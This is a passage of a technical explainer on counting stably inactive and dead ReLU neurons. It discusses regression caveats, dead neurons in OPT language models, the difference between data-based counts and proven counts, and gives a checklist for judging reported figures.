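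The R² values make the fit look like stronger evidence than it is. The penalty affects both quantities, so they would move together even if neither affected the other. The accuracies in the MNIST table span less than one percentage point. The relationship fails again at the strongest penalties, where the share of neurons removed levels off at about 24 per cent while accuracy keeps dropping. The regressions cover only networks of one shape trained with one kind of penalty, and they give no reason to expect a network with many stable neurons to be inaccurate. The regularised network with 18 per cent of its neurons removed was as accurate as the unregularised one.

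### Dead neurons counted on data

Language models can have many "dead" neurons, which stay off on every input in a data set. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons never turned on for any text in a large, varied data set.

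That figure isn't comparable with the 18 per cent that Serra and colleagues removed from an MNIST classifier, because a dead neuron might still turn on for an input outside the data set. If the data lie inside the domain, the number of dead neurons is an upper limit on the number of stably inactive ones, and more data can only lower it. The number proved stably inactive is a lower limit, which can only increase as the bounds improve.

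The number of neurons that look dead can change a lot with the inputs tested. In the worked network, five of the seven neurons (71 per cent) are off on the single input (0.2, 0.5), but only D and Q (29 per cent) are off on both that input and (0.9, 0.6). D and Q are stably inactive on the unit square.

Counts of dead neurons also leave out neurons that are always on, such as A and P. Serra and colleagues found that 32 to 42 per cent of the neurons in their classifiers kept one state on a data set. That figure includes both dead and always-on neurons, so it is closer to the share of neurons that are stable.

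The share of neurons that are stable in small boxes also differs from the count of dead neurons because a neuron can be off in one box and on in another. Every neuron in the worked network is stable in the boxes of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.6), but B, C and R are off in the first box and on in the second. A classifier can therefore have 97 per cent of its neurons stable around each image and no neuron that is dead across all images.

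Many newer language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. The outputs of these functions are almost never exactly zero, so a count of "dead" neurons depends on the chosen threshold. A GELU neuron is also not exactly linear over any range of inputs, so the definition of stability used here does not apply to it.

### Questions to ask about a reported count

1. Which domain does the count cover? For boxes around images, ask for the radius and whether the network was trained for it. For a data set, ask how large and varied it was.
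2. Which method proved the neurons stable? On the unit square, interval arithmetic proves two of the seven neurons stable, backward substitution three and an exact method all four.
3. Which layers and which neurons does it include? For the same MNIST network, the stable share is 94 per cent overall and 68 per cent in the last hidden layer. It is also worth asking whether the total includes neurons that someone had already pruned or replaced, and whether "stable" covers neurons that are always on.
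4. Did the authors count undecided neurons as unstable? If they did, the stable share is only a lower limit. The most useful reports give three numbers: neurons proved stable, neurons that two inputs show to be unstable, and neurons that remain undecided.
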